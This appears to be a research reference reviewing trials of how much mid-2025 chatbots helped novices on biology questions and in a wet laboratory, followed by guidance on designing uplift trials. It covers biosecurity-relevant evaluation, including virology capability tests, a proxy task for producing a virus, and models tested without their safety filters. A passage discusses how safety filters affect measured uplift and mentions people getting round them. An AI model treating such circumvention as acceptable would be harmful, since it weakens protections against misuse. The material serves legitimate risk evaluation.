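The first three scores come from Zhang and colleagues and the last from the Hindustan Times. On these figures, AI closed 132% of the gap between novices and specialists. The loss in use appears to be 27 to 33 percentage points, but that is probably too high because the models in the last row are newer than the ones the novices used. The models the novices used also scored higher alone, on average, than the assisted novices did on this test, though presumably by a smaller margin.

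Four of the eight question sets had specialists' scores for comparison. Novices with AI beat the specialists on three of them, including this one, and scored lower on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (0.253 against 0.325). The novices' extra time alone can't explain their scores, since it did little for the control group, but specialists might have made better use of it. A fairer test would compare the specialists' answers with those the novices gave after half an hour.

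An organisation choosing between a virologist and a novice with a chatbot would normally let the virologist use a chatbot too, but the trial has no score for virologists with chatbots.

### A large ratio and a low score

AI made the novices about 3.5 times as accurate across all the tasks, but their accuracy was still only a little over 17%.

On three of the sets, including the virology test, the marking makes large ratios likely, because an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Suppose a question has six statements and someone judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is then:

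score = p⁶

Someone who tosses a coin for each statement scores 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If every question had six statements, the scores on the virology test would correspond to these values of p:

| | Whole questions right | Single statements right (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 5.1% | 61% |
| Specialists | 22.2% | 78% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 81% |

In this simplified picture, AI raises people's accuracy in judging single statements by a third, from 61% to 81%, but because of how answers are marked, their score rises more than fivefold. The novices' lead over the specialists shrinks to three percentage points.

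Counting whole questions is better when a single mistake would ruin an experiment, while counting single statements better shows how much the novices understood. Zhang and colleagues also counted the changes each answer would need to become correct. People with AI did better on this measure too, on all three sets marked this way, so the strict marking didn't create the gain.

### When the model does better alone

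Many of the novices would have scored higher if they had pasted each question into a model and copied its answer. On LAB-Bench, for example, models alone scored 0.633, while novices with AI scored 0.422. By Zhang and colleagues' count, novices with AI outscored the average model on only two of the eight sets, although they were also slightly ahead on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

In the Oxford trial, people often left symptoms out of their messages. Missing information is a less likely explanation here, because each question was already written out in full. More of the loss probably came from what people asked the models to do and which answers they accepted.

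Most participants asked for direct answers at some point, but most also tried to check what they were told, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. One participant found that Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about whether water could be used in an experiment, and had to do more research to decide between them. Checking is sensible, but a novice who rejects a model's answer will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This doesn't prove that deferring helped, since people may defer more on questions where the models give clear and correct answers.

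Some of the models' advantage may also have come from better instructions. The researchers' program asked the models for every true statement. One participant, however, complained that a model looked for the best answers instead of all the correct ones, which is a serious mistake when an answer has to be complete.

The clearest exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working with a person is particularly valuable on open-ended questions, but the evidence for this is thin. The novices' score of 0.278 on 18 questions is five right answers, and with four they would have been about level with the best model. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this exam early because some participants found its questions online. Participants could use Deep Research, a Gemini feature that searches the web and writes a report,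 while the models working alone apparently had only the question.

Novices also beat the average model on Long-Form Virology, but the comparison was unfair to the models. Two of the four models refused most or all of the requests and got zero for each refusal. The models also had to find the key paper themselves. The researchers marked them on three criteria that they dropped for the human participants, because the participants' instructions had omitted the relevant part by mistake.

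Copying the model's answer would have been a good strategy on most of these sets, but the novices had no way of knowing that, and their own confidence was a poor guide. When people with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the control group. But AI also made people certain more often, so they could still be certain and wrong more often. For example, if people with AI were certain of 40 answers in every 100 and the control group of 20, the people with AI would be certain and wrong 22 times and the control group 13 times.

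### How secure the result is

The trial included 57 people, but the results on six of the eight sets come from only ten of them. Those ten gave about 400 answers, going by the number of participants listed for each question. This is much less informative than one answer each from 400 people, because anyone who is unusually good or bad with chatbots affects dozens of answers.

The participants were not typical members of the public. Most of those who answered the written questions were staff working on site. Although the participants were novices in biology, some in both groups had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, according to Scale Labs. People who rarely use chatbots might therefore gain less.

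Some participants worked both with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's work in the two conditions, which matters in such a small group. But someone who learned a concept from a model could use it later without one, which would make uplift look smaller. Uplift would look larger if people who had got used to a model gave up sooner without it, which might also happen.

Participants knew whether they had AI, and their notes show that some of the control group thought they were missing out. The researchers paid participants by the hour, $28 for the written questions and $50 for the programming tasks, with no bonus for right answers. They argue that this gave people little reason to use a chatbot secretly. The same pay scheme also gave them little reason to persevere with a hard question using only a search engine.

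Letting participants choose between several models makes the trial more like ordinary use, since people can switch between chatbots at home. But it also prevents the trial from showing how much any one model helped. The choice of models changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the trial. Only 11% of participants used it, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results.

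Even allowing for these objections, novices with models from the first half of 2025 gave many more right answers to biology questions than novices with web search alone. The gain appeared in both groups of participants and on seven of the eight question sets, and on several sets it was too big for a modest difference in effort to explain. The size of the gain is much less certain, and a repeat with a few hundred participants could easily produce a ratio of 2 or 6.

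A widely repeated finding about safeguards calls for more caution. The abstract reports that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information that could be misused. That figure is the share whose notes gave no sign of difficulty, which is weaker evidence because people don't write down everything that happens. A language model sorted the notes, and it recorded AI refusals for 22% of the control group, who had no AI. The percentages for people with AI also fit counts out of 77, although the trial had only 57 participants, so the analysis must have counted some people more than once.

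### A trial that measures answers

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the trial "a human benchmark study". The description fits because Zhang and colleagues added people to tests that developers had already been giving to models. This solves one problem with benchmark scores by showing what users get out of a model, but the questions still measure the same thing.

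Researchers disagree about what the Virology Capabilities Test measures. SecureBio describes it as a benchmark of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it more narrowly, as a test of practical virology knowledge that doesn't measure whether someone could carry out a whole project.

Better scores on written biology questions seem to show only that AI helps novices answer such questions. A written question can test whether someone knows the likely cause of a failed experiment, which textbooks may not explain. But a novice in a laboratory would also have to notice the failure, describe it and fix it by hand. Hong and colleagues gave novices this kind of work in a trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), and AI did not significantly increase the share who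 completed it.

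## Novices working in a biology laboratory with AI

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks to work in a biology laboratory, some of them with AI. The AI models were of the same generation as those that had made participants in Zhang and colleagues' study about 3.5 times as accurate on written questions.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial with a researcher from METR. According to METR (2026), the trial tested whether novices could use AI to do laboratory tasks they couldn't do otherwise.

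Participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. But about half were studying a biological subject, so the group probably knew more of the vocabulary than the English and film graduates who answered Zhang and colleagues' questions.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, and held 39 sessions of four hours each. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read forums but not post in them, while software blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use the same sources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The researchers chose these models because they scored well on biology benchmarks, including one about molecular cloning. Everyone took a four-hour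 course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

The five tasks together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the virus was harmless.

- Micropipetting: measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately
- Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and growing
- Molecular cloning: joining pieces of DNA
- Virus production: getting cells to make the virus
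- RNA quantification: measuring how much RNA a sample contains

The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The instructions gave only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method, work out what the equipment was for and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but received training only in safety.

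The trial is much closer to real work than a written question is, but the researchers supplied a working laboratory and everything in it, and they set each task separately. The trial therefore can't show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

The people judging the work did not know which participants had AI, though the participants themselves did. Each participant labelled samples with a secret code, two couriers with no role in the assessment collected them, and the researchers mixed the two groups' samples before testing. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their primary endpoint, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. After the trial they lowered the pass mark for virus production, because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They did this before learning who was in which group,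 so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run.

### What the novices completed

Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, four with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). A one-sided test for an advantage to the AI group gave a P value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time.

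The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but every confidence interval includes a ratio of 1:

| | Without AI | With AI | Relative uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
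| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture (P = 0.059). The AI group needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as if they had taken until the end. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it (P = 0.025).

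This last comparison is weaker than its P value suggests. Participants knew their group when they decided whether to keep attending, so those who stayed in one group may not be comparable to those who stayed in the other, although each group kept exactly 64. The researchers also tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

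To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided every task except micropipetting into steps. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of cloning. Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17, with the same exception. Both counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a few more people in one group start a task, that group may lead at every later step.

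A better analysis looks at how far each person got on each task. On this measure, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. But the result can depend on which steps are chosen. For virus production, ten people in each group reached the intermediate milestone that the researchers had named in advance. The list of steps used in this analysis sets a lower pass mark for the same measurement, and the AI group was ahead at that mark.

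Getting further without finishing could still be useful. A novice who reaches the last step in week eight may complete it in week ten, which is unlikely for one who never started. The trial ended too soon to test this.

### No significant difference is not no effect

The confidence interval for all three core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. So few people succeeded that if one more AI user had finished, the two groups would have been almost level. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

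But the trial does rule out a large absolute uplift, because the interval for the AI group's completion rate minus the control group's (T − C) runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group would finish, a difference of more than 20 points. Outside forecasters also overestimated the uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* covers predictions from specialists and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Hong and colleagues report that these forecasters predicted 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it.

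The forecasters' predicted gain of 15 points is well outside the interval for absolute uplift, but their predicted ratio, 27/12 or 2.25, is inside the interval for relative uplift. Both can be true because only 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, and 2.25 times that is about 15%, a gain of only 8 points. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how many novices would finish, but they may have been less wrong about how much AI would multiply that number.

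So few participants completed all three tasks that Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with a range of plausible effects and uses the data to narrow it. This one assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so results from tasks with many successes, such as cell culture, help estimate the effects on tasks with few. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill.

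For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The earlier interval has the same upper limit by coincidence.) A 95% credible interval, unlike a confidence interval, has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold. If 10% of novices could do a task without AI, a ratio of 1.42 would mean that 14% could do it with AI, and the interval would run from about 7% to 26%. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

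For the three core tasks together, the statistical model's estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the ratio in the raw data was 0.79. The two can fall on opposite sides of 1 because the model uses everyone's results on every task, not just those of the nine people who finished. This is a reasonable way to handle rare successes, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few there were. It also works less well if AI helps with some tasks and misleads people on others, because an average would hide the difference.

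The results suggest that mid-2025 models gave these novices a small benefit, probably larger on some tasks than others. They are strong evidence against the idea that AI could quickly enable most novices to do this work, though they don't support the claim that it was useless in the laboratory.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller trial points in the same direction, but with only ten participants it doesn't add much certainty. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use the internet and OpenAI's o1, an older model than any of the main ones in the 2025 summer trial. The other five had only the internet. Everyone had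 three days to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common task in biology.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Completed day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Completed the whole task at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Three successes with AI against one without would be a large uplift if the result held up in a bigger group, but it could be due to chance. If AI had no effect and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time.

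One more person in each group succeeded at the second attempt. By the paper's counts, that makes two of five without AI and four of five with it, but its text gives the total for the group without AI as three. Uplift after two attempts was therefore 40 percentage points if the correct total is two, or 20 if it is three.

The researchers also helped people who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt. This let them observe more of the task, but neither group worked entirely on its own. Without that help, a novice using the same model at home might have given up on the first day.

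Because so few people took part, the observations may be more useful than the scores. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, which the researchers expected to suit people with no training. Most found it distracting and went back to text. They also kept getting instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The researchers didn't see this problem with o1, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. Some laypeople interviewed by Kopka and colleagues had made a similar complaint about medical advice.

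### Tacit knowledge

The small effect in the 2025 summer trial has two main explanations. If the novices mostly lacked practical skill, improved written advice from newer models may not help them much. If the models gave them bad advice, newer and better models could help a lot.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the hard part of laboratory biology is practical skill. Instructions for most techniques have been available for decades, so on this view a chatbot helps with finding them, which was already easy. Biologists learn by working beside someone experienced and by failing repeatedly, and much of what they learn is hard to write down. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on the angle, the speed and the kind of liquid, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts.

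Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They distinguish know-how that someone could write down but usually doesn't, physical skill that takes practice, and knowledge that a group holds between its members. They also give rough estimates of how long various skills take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
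|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that a lack of expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but they think many people could learn basic laboratory skills. American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and secondary-school students take part in international competitions to engineer biological systems. This is fairly weak evidence about people working alone, since most of those students had teachers.

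The 2025 trial provides better evidence, because its novices had no teacher. In the control group, 78% eventually passed the pipetting test, and half the group passed within about three days. Those who passed typically needed eight attempts. More than half also succeeded at cell culture, which requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these results challenge the assumption that people need a mentor to learn such skills. Olvera's point may still hold for more delicate work, since passing a pipetting test doesn't show that someone can handle fragile molecules.

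Basic manual skill therefore doesn't seem to have been the main barrier, but practical knowledge could still partly explain AI's small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group's ranking slightly overstates its preference for YouTube, because votes for AI were split among several models. Still, people may well learn to handle cells more easily by watching somebody than by reading a description.

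Participants may also have used the models badly. The AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of its members never uploaded an image. A photograph of an experiment could show things that a novice wouldn't know how to describe. People who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and neither were people with more prior experience with AI. However, with about 77 users, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage in either case.

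Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while people who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. The consultants in the data-science trial, by contrast, had become more optimistic about GPT-4 after a few hours. One possible reason is that an experiment eventually fails if the advice is wrong, whereas a consultant may hand in a flawed analysis without ever finding out.

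### Wrong advice

The Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, as saying that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to find out how much these errors mattered. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks.

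They concentrated on molecular cloning, where the AI group had done slightly worse than the control group. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. This required no manual skill, and a model could in principle do it from the information available.

The original results counted a request for materials as correct if it included the right pieces among several others. By that count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which made it look as if most of the others had chosen correctly and then failed at the lab work. The notebooks showed that many people had used the wrong pieces from their requests.

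Rodriguez and colleagues recorded what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded.

| | Original coding | Coding from the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choices | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
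| Success rate after the right choices | 12/56 = 21% | 12/29 = 41% |

The new coding weakens the argument that practical skill was the only important barrier, because about half of the people who requested materials would have failed however good their lab work was.

The 41% is best read as an upper estimate of how well novices could do the practical part. The 29 were probably more careful or more capable than the 31 who made the wrong choices, so the 31 might have done worse at the bench even with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell what they would have achieved.

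Using the last attempt may also raise the success rate. Someone might make the right choices in week four, fail in the lab work, wrongly blame the materials and switch to others. The new coding would count this person as having chosen wrongly, although the first failure was a practical one. Counting six such people as having chosen correctly would lower the success rate from 12/29 (41%) to 12/35 (34%).

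Even taking 41% at face value, 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed. Some may have run out of time or received bad advice about a later step, but practical difficulties probably account for many of these failures. In the whole AI group, the losses on this task look like this:

77 assigned → 60 requested materials (78%) → 29 made the right choices (48%) → 12 succeeded (41%)

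More than half of the participants who reached the choice chose wrongly, and more than half of those who chose correctly failed afterwards. At least for cloning, neither problem is enough to explain the failures by itself. The new coding doesn't cover virus production, where even fewer control participants succeeded.

These figures describe only the AI group, and it is unclear whether the researchers recoded the control group's notebooks in the same way. Without that comparison, the recoding can't show whether AI made people's choices better or worse. For example, if only a third of the control group's choices were right, AI would have helped with choosing even though half of its users chose wrongly. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group requested materials sooner and that the two groups requested the right ones at similar rates, but they counted requests containing extra pieces as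 correct.

SecureBio isn't neutral in this dispute, since it develops the Virology Capabilities Test and warns about biological risks from AI. But its counts are specific, and anyone with access to the notebooks could check them. The counts also fit what the original researchers reported about the models' mistakes in this task.

The researchers had chosen these models partly for their scores on a cloning benchmark, yet the models often gave novices wrong advice about cloning. The novices' messages were often less clear than benchmark questions, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed poorly on low-quality prompts. Some of the wrong advice may therefore have resulted from poorly described problems, as in the Oxford trial.

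### What better advice could change

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants, and give much more reliable advice when the prompt is poor. The researchers expect that future trials could find greater uplift. This is plausible, and it partly answers the objection that AI can't help with laboratory work because the barrier is entirely practical.

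Testing a newer model on old conversations can show that it would have avoided a particular mistake, but measuring uplift, meaning how many more people would have finished, requires a new trial. The person who wrote the old message never saw the new answer, and might have misread it or trusted a forum instead. A different answer would also have changed their next message.

The numbers for cloning give a rough idea of how much difference better advice could make. Suppose a newer model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices. The result would depend on how well the 31 who had chosen wrongly then did at the bench:

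| If those 31 people had | Successes among 77 | Success rate | Absolute uplift over the control group's 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done as well as the other 29 | about 25 | 32% | 14 points |
| Done half as well | about 18 | 24% | 5 points |
| All failed | 12 | 16% | −3 points |

So correcting these choices might have produced a substantial uplift on this task or none. But the calculation changes only one step. A newer model might also help people interpret a failed attempt, and some of the 17 who never requested materials might start the task with its help.

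As of November 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have given novices a model from 2026. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial as models and people's skill in using them improve. The estimate of about 1.4 applies to models from mid-2025, so it may be too low for the models novices can use now.

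## How to design a trial that measures uplift to non-experts

Anyone who repeats Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with newer models will face the same choices, including whom to recruit, what the control group may use and how much to teach participants about AI. These choices affect the measured uplift even when the model stays the same.

Much of the published advice comes from people who have run such trials. Paskov and colleagues, in a study led from RAND, held interviews in July and August 2025 about trials with a median of 110 participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adapts practice from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering into 33 guidelines, though nobody has yet tested whether following them leads to better trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results and an appendix with preliminary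 advice on trials with people. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial drew five lessons from it in a post for METR.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a chatbot would let its marketing staff analyse customer data, a job its data analysts normally do.

### The people and the task

Job titles are only a rough guide to knowledge distance, since some marketers have studied statistics. A short test of the field's vocabulary, methods and usual checks is a better measure. If the analysts average 90% on the test and a marketer scores 35%, her knowledge distance is 55 percentage points. The test should use different problems from the main task, so that taking it doesn't give participants practice at the task.

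*Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring participants' knowledge of the field and skill with AI before randomly assigning them to groups. People who have just learned that they won't get AI may not try as hard on a test.

Chance can still make small groups unequal. If 6 of 20 marketers can already code, random assignment will put at least five of those six in the same group about one time in seven. Researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning half of the coders and half of the non-coders to the group that uses AI.

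The people researchers most want to study are often unavailable. One specialist told Paskov and colleagues that a legal study had used law students because lawyers were too expensive. Misuse researchers can't recruit terrorists, and organisations sometimes use their own staff instead. According to *STREAM*, employees of AI companies may be more technically skilled than many of the people they stand in for. This could bias the result in either direction.

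A trial can detect only the mistakes that its task allows people to make. If the researchers give the marketers a clean spreadsheet and a precise question, nobody can choose the wrong data or ask the wrong question. The trial will probably overestimate how much a chatbot helps in ordinary work, where people make both mistakes.

More realistic trials cost more. Few budgets allow a trial both to follow a whole job from start to finish and to study one step closely. Letting participants choose their own method is cheap when the task needs only a spreadsheet, but expensive in a laboratory, which would need equipment for every method they might choose. Asking participants for written plans is much cheaper, but many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM* thought such plans were a highly dubious substitute for carrying out a dangerous project.

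Even a realistic task covers only one way of reaching a goal. A specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one route to causing harm doesn't rule out uplift on routes the study left out. Likewise, a chatbot that can't help the company's marketers forecast sales may still help them summarise a survey, so the trial should include several kinds of analysis.

A pilot with a few people can show whether a task is so easy or so hard that AI cannot make a difference. It can also catch unclear instructions, which caused trouble in Zhang and colleagues' long virology task.

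### What the control group may use

NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, defines uplift relative to a "status quo" such as the internet. For a marketer, the status quo could be a search engine, a colleague in the analytics team or the chatbot she already uses at home. A trial that took all of these away from the control group would overstate the benefit her company could expect.

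Search engines now include AI summaries, which makes even an internet-only control group hard to define. Some developers have therefore tried to limit the control group to online resources from 2023. This gives a cleaner comparison with the time before widespread AI, but the marketers no longer work under those conditions. If the company wants to know what it would gain by buying a chatbot now, the control group should use the current web, including AI summaries.

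Updating the comparison every year can also hide a large change. Suppose people score 20 without AI, 30 with the first model, 40 with the second and 50 with the third. Trials that compare each model with the previous one will each find an uplift of 10 points, although people now score 2.5 times as much as they did without AI. A specialist quoted by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial can avoid it by including both a group with the previous model and a group with no AI.

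The two groups' conditions should be as similar as possible apart from AI access. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests giving both groups the same program, with the AI features switched off for the control group. If the AI group also gets a checklist or a better layout, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the model.

### Typical use or the most a model can do

Elicitation is the training, tools and prompting that bring out what a model can do for its user. Researchers disagree about how much elicitation a trial should provide, partly because they want to answer different questions. One specialist complained to Paskov and colleagues that people conflate how well users do with AI today and how well they would do a few years after a model's release, once they were much better at using it.

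One reason to test typical use is that most people get little training. If the company plans to hand out chatbot accounts with a one-page guide, a trial with a week of coaching would exaggerate what it will gain. Coaching also makes it harder to tell whether the AI or the training caused a gain, which is why *Principles and Guidelines* warns against giving only the AI group extra training.

The case for maximal use is strongest in safety testing, where a few skilled users matter more than the average one. Most practitioners interviewed for *STREAM* thought that participants in such tests should get training or already know the tools. METR's post says that outsiders may need months to build software that makes a new model more useful. A trial run soon after the model's release, without such software, could therefore underestimate what people will later do with it.

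Neither approach is right for every purpose, and a trial can test both by assigning the training at random too. These are invented average scores for four groups of marketers:

| | No training | Four-hour course |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 20 | 25 |
| Web search and AI | 30 | 45 |

Uplift is 10 points for untrained marketers and 20 for trained ones. Without the trained control group, the researchers would have compared 45 with 20 and found an uplift of 25. The extra 5 points come from the course, which might teach some data analysis while demonstrating the chatbot. Researchers who can't run four groups can give everyone the course, as Hong and colleagues did, but then they can't measure uplift for untrained users.

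No training course brings out everything a model can do. If a trained group shows no uplift, that is evidence against a large benefit at that level of skill, but people with six months' practice might still do better. Training can also encourage people to rely on AI too much. *STREAM* reports that, according to some practitioners, participants with AI neglected the ordinary web, although they could use both.

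Safeguards also affect the uplift a trial measures. Suppose a model would raise people's average score from 20 to 40, but its safety filter blocks help for half of them, who gain nothing. The AI group will average 30, so the measured uplift will be 10 points. That figure is right for the product as sold, provided that people can't get round the filter. To measure how much the model could help someone who did get round it, researchers need to test a version without the filter, under careful supervision.

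Participants who have access to several models can check one against another, which may improve their answers. But a developer testing its own model would normally have to limit participants to that model.

### Scoring the work, then taking the AI away

Researchers should name the primary endpoint, the single outcome on which the main conclusion rests, before they see any data. If they test 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups at the 5% level, they should expect two or three false positives even when AI makes no difference (48 × 0.05 = 2.4).

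The endpoint should also match the decision the trial will inform. The company wants correct analyses, so measuring only speed could make a chatbot look useful when it helps marketers reach wrong answers sooner. Measuring how persuasive a report is would be worse, because graders in BCG's first trial found AI users' recommendations more persuasive even when the recommendations were wrong.

Graders shouldn't know which participants had AI, because their opinion of chatbots could affect the marks. Removing names and shuffling the reports helps, but graders may still recognise a chatbot's style. Researchers can test for this by asking graders to guess which reports came from the AI group. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked. Where possible, a program should check the answers instead of a grader, for example by comparing a sales total with the correct one.

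Graders also need to agree with each other. One measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between reports. *Principles and Guidelines* gives 0.70 as an example of a minimum. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to this correlation, so a trial that would need 100 people per group with perfect grading needs about 143 at 0.70.

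Participants almost always know whether they have AI, and this can distort the result in either direction. Some people without it get discouraged, which makes uplift look larger, while others work harder to prove they don't need it, which makes uplift look smaller. Researchers can detect large differences in effort by recording how long people work and how often they revise their answers. It is less clear whether to correct for these differences, because extra effort can be part of the benefit. If having a chatbot makes marketers keener to analyse data, for example, their company may want to count that.

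A later test without AI shows whether the marketers have learned to analyse data or can do it only with the chatbot. Wiles and colleagues gave their consultants such a test straight after the tasks. A test a month later would measure lasting skill better, though more people would miss it. It should use new data and a new question, because repeating the old ones would partly test memory.

Both groups have to take the later test. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends offering the control group AI after the study, in fairness to them. The researchers should wait until after that test, or they will no longer have a group without AI to compare with the AI users.

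### Putting insiders and outsiders on the same tasks

A trial with marketers alone can measure how much AI helps them, but not whether it helps them more than it helps analysts. That takes a crossed design, in which insiders and outsiders do the same tasks and chance decides who in each group gets AI. It needs the scores C, T and E from the first section of this reference, and a new one, S, for specialists with AI. These are invented percentages of correct answers:

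| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders (marketers) | C = 20 | T = 40 | 20 points |
| Insiders (analysts) | E = 80 | S = 90 | 10 points |

The extra help that AI gives to outsiders is a difference of differences:

(T − C) − (S − E) = (40 − 20) − (90 − 80) = 10 points

This is also the amount by which AI narrows the gap between the two groups, from 60 points without AI to 50 with it.

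But the insiders' errors fell from 20 to 10 in every 100 answers, a drop of half, while the outsiders' errors fell from 80 to 60, a drop of a quarter. Whether AI helps outsiders more therefore depends on the scale:

| Scale | Outsiders | Insiders | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 20 | 10 | Outsiders |
| Ratio of correct answers | 2.0 | 1.1 | Outsiders |
| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 2.25 | Outsiders |
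| Share of errors removed | 25% | 50% | Insiders |

All four rows correctly describe the same scores. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the scores, because afterwards they could pick one to support either conclusion. A company with a limited number of chatbot accounts and the same number of tasks for each group should count points, because each account given to a marketer adds more correct answers. Someone studying how much of each group's remaining difficulty AI can remove would use the share of errors removed.

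The crossed design also allows a fairer comparison between marketers and analysts. Comparing marketers with AI (40) to analysts without it (80) makes sense only if the analysts will keep working without it. If the analysts can use chatbots too, the relevant gap is 50 points.

Running the chatbot alone on the same tasks shows what the people contributed. Suppose marketers using the chatbot score 40 and analysts using it score 90. If the chatbot scores 60 by itself, the marketers are losing 20 points and the analysts are adding 30. If it scores 40, the marketers may be copying its answers. The chatbot should get the same files and instructions as the participants, because a neater version of the question would raise its score and make the marketers' loss look larger.

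A trial should measure the insiders' score without AI as carefully as the outsiders'. *Position* reviewed 115 human baselines for AI tests and found that their methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough. *STREAM* asks developers to report how much time, money and equipment the people in a baseline had. If the analysts had to rush and scored only 60, the marketers with AI would appear to have closed half of the expert gap instead of a third.

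In a crossed design, researchers can randomise access to AI but not people's professions. The trial therefore gives a sound estimate of each group's uplift, but the difference between the groups' uplifts may be due to something other than knowledge of the field. For example, analysts may use chatbots more often than marketers do.

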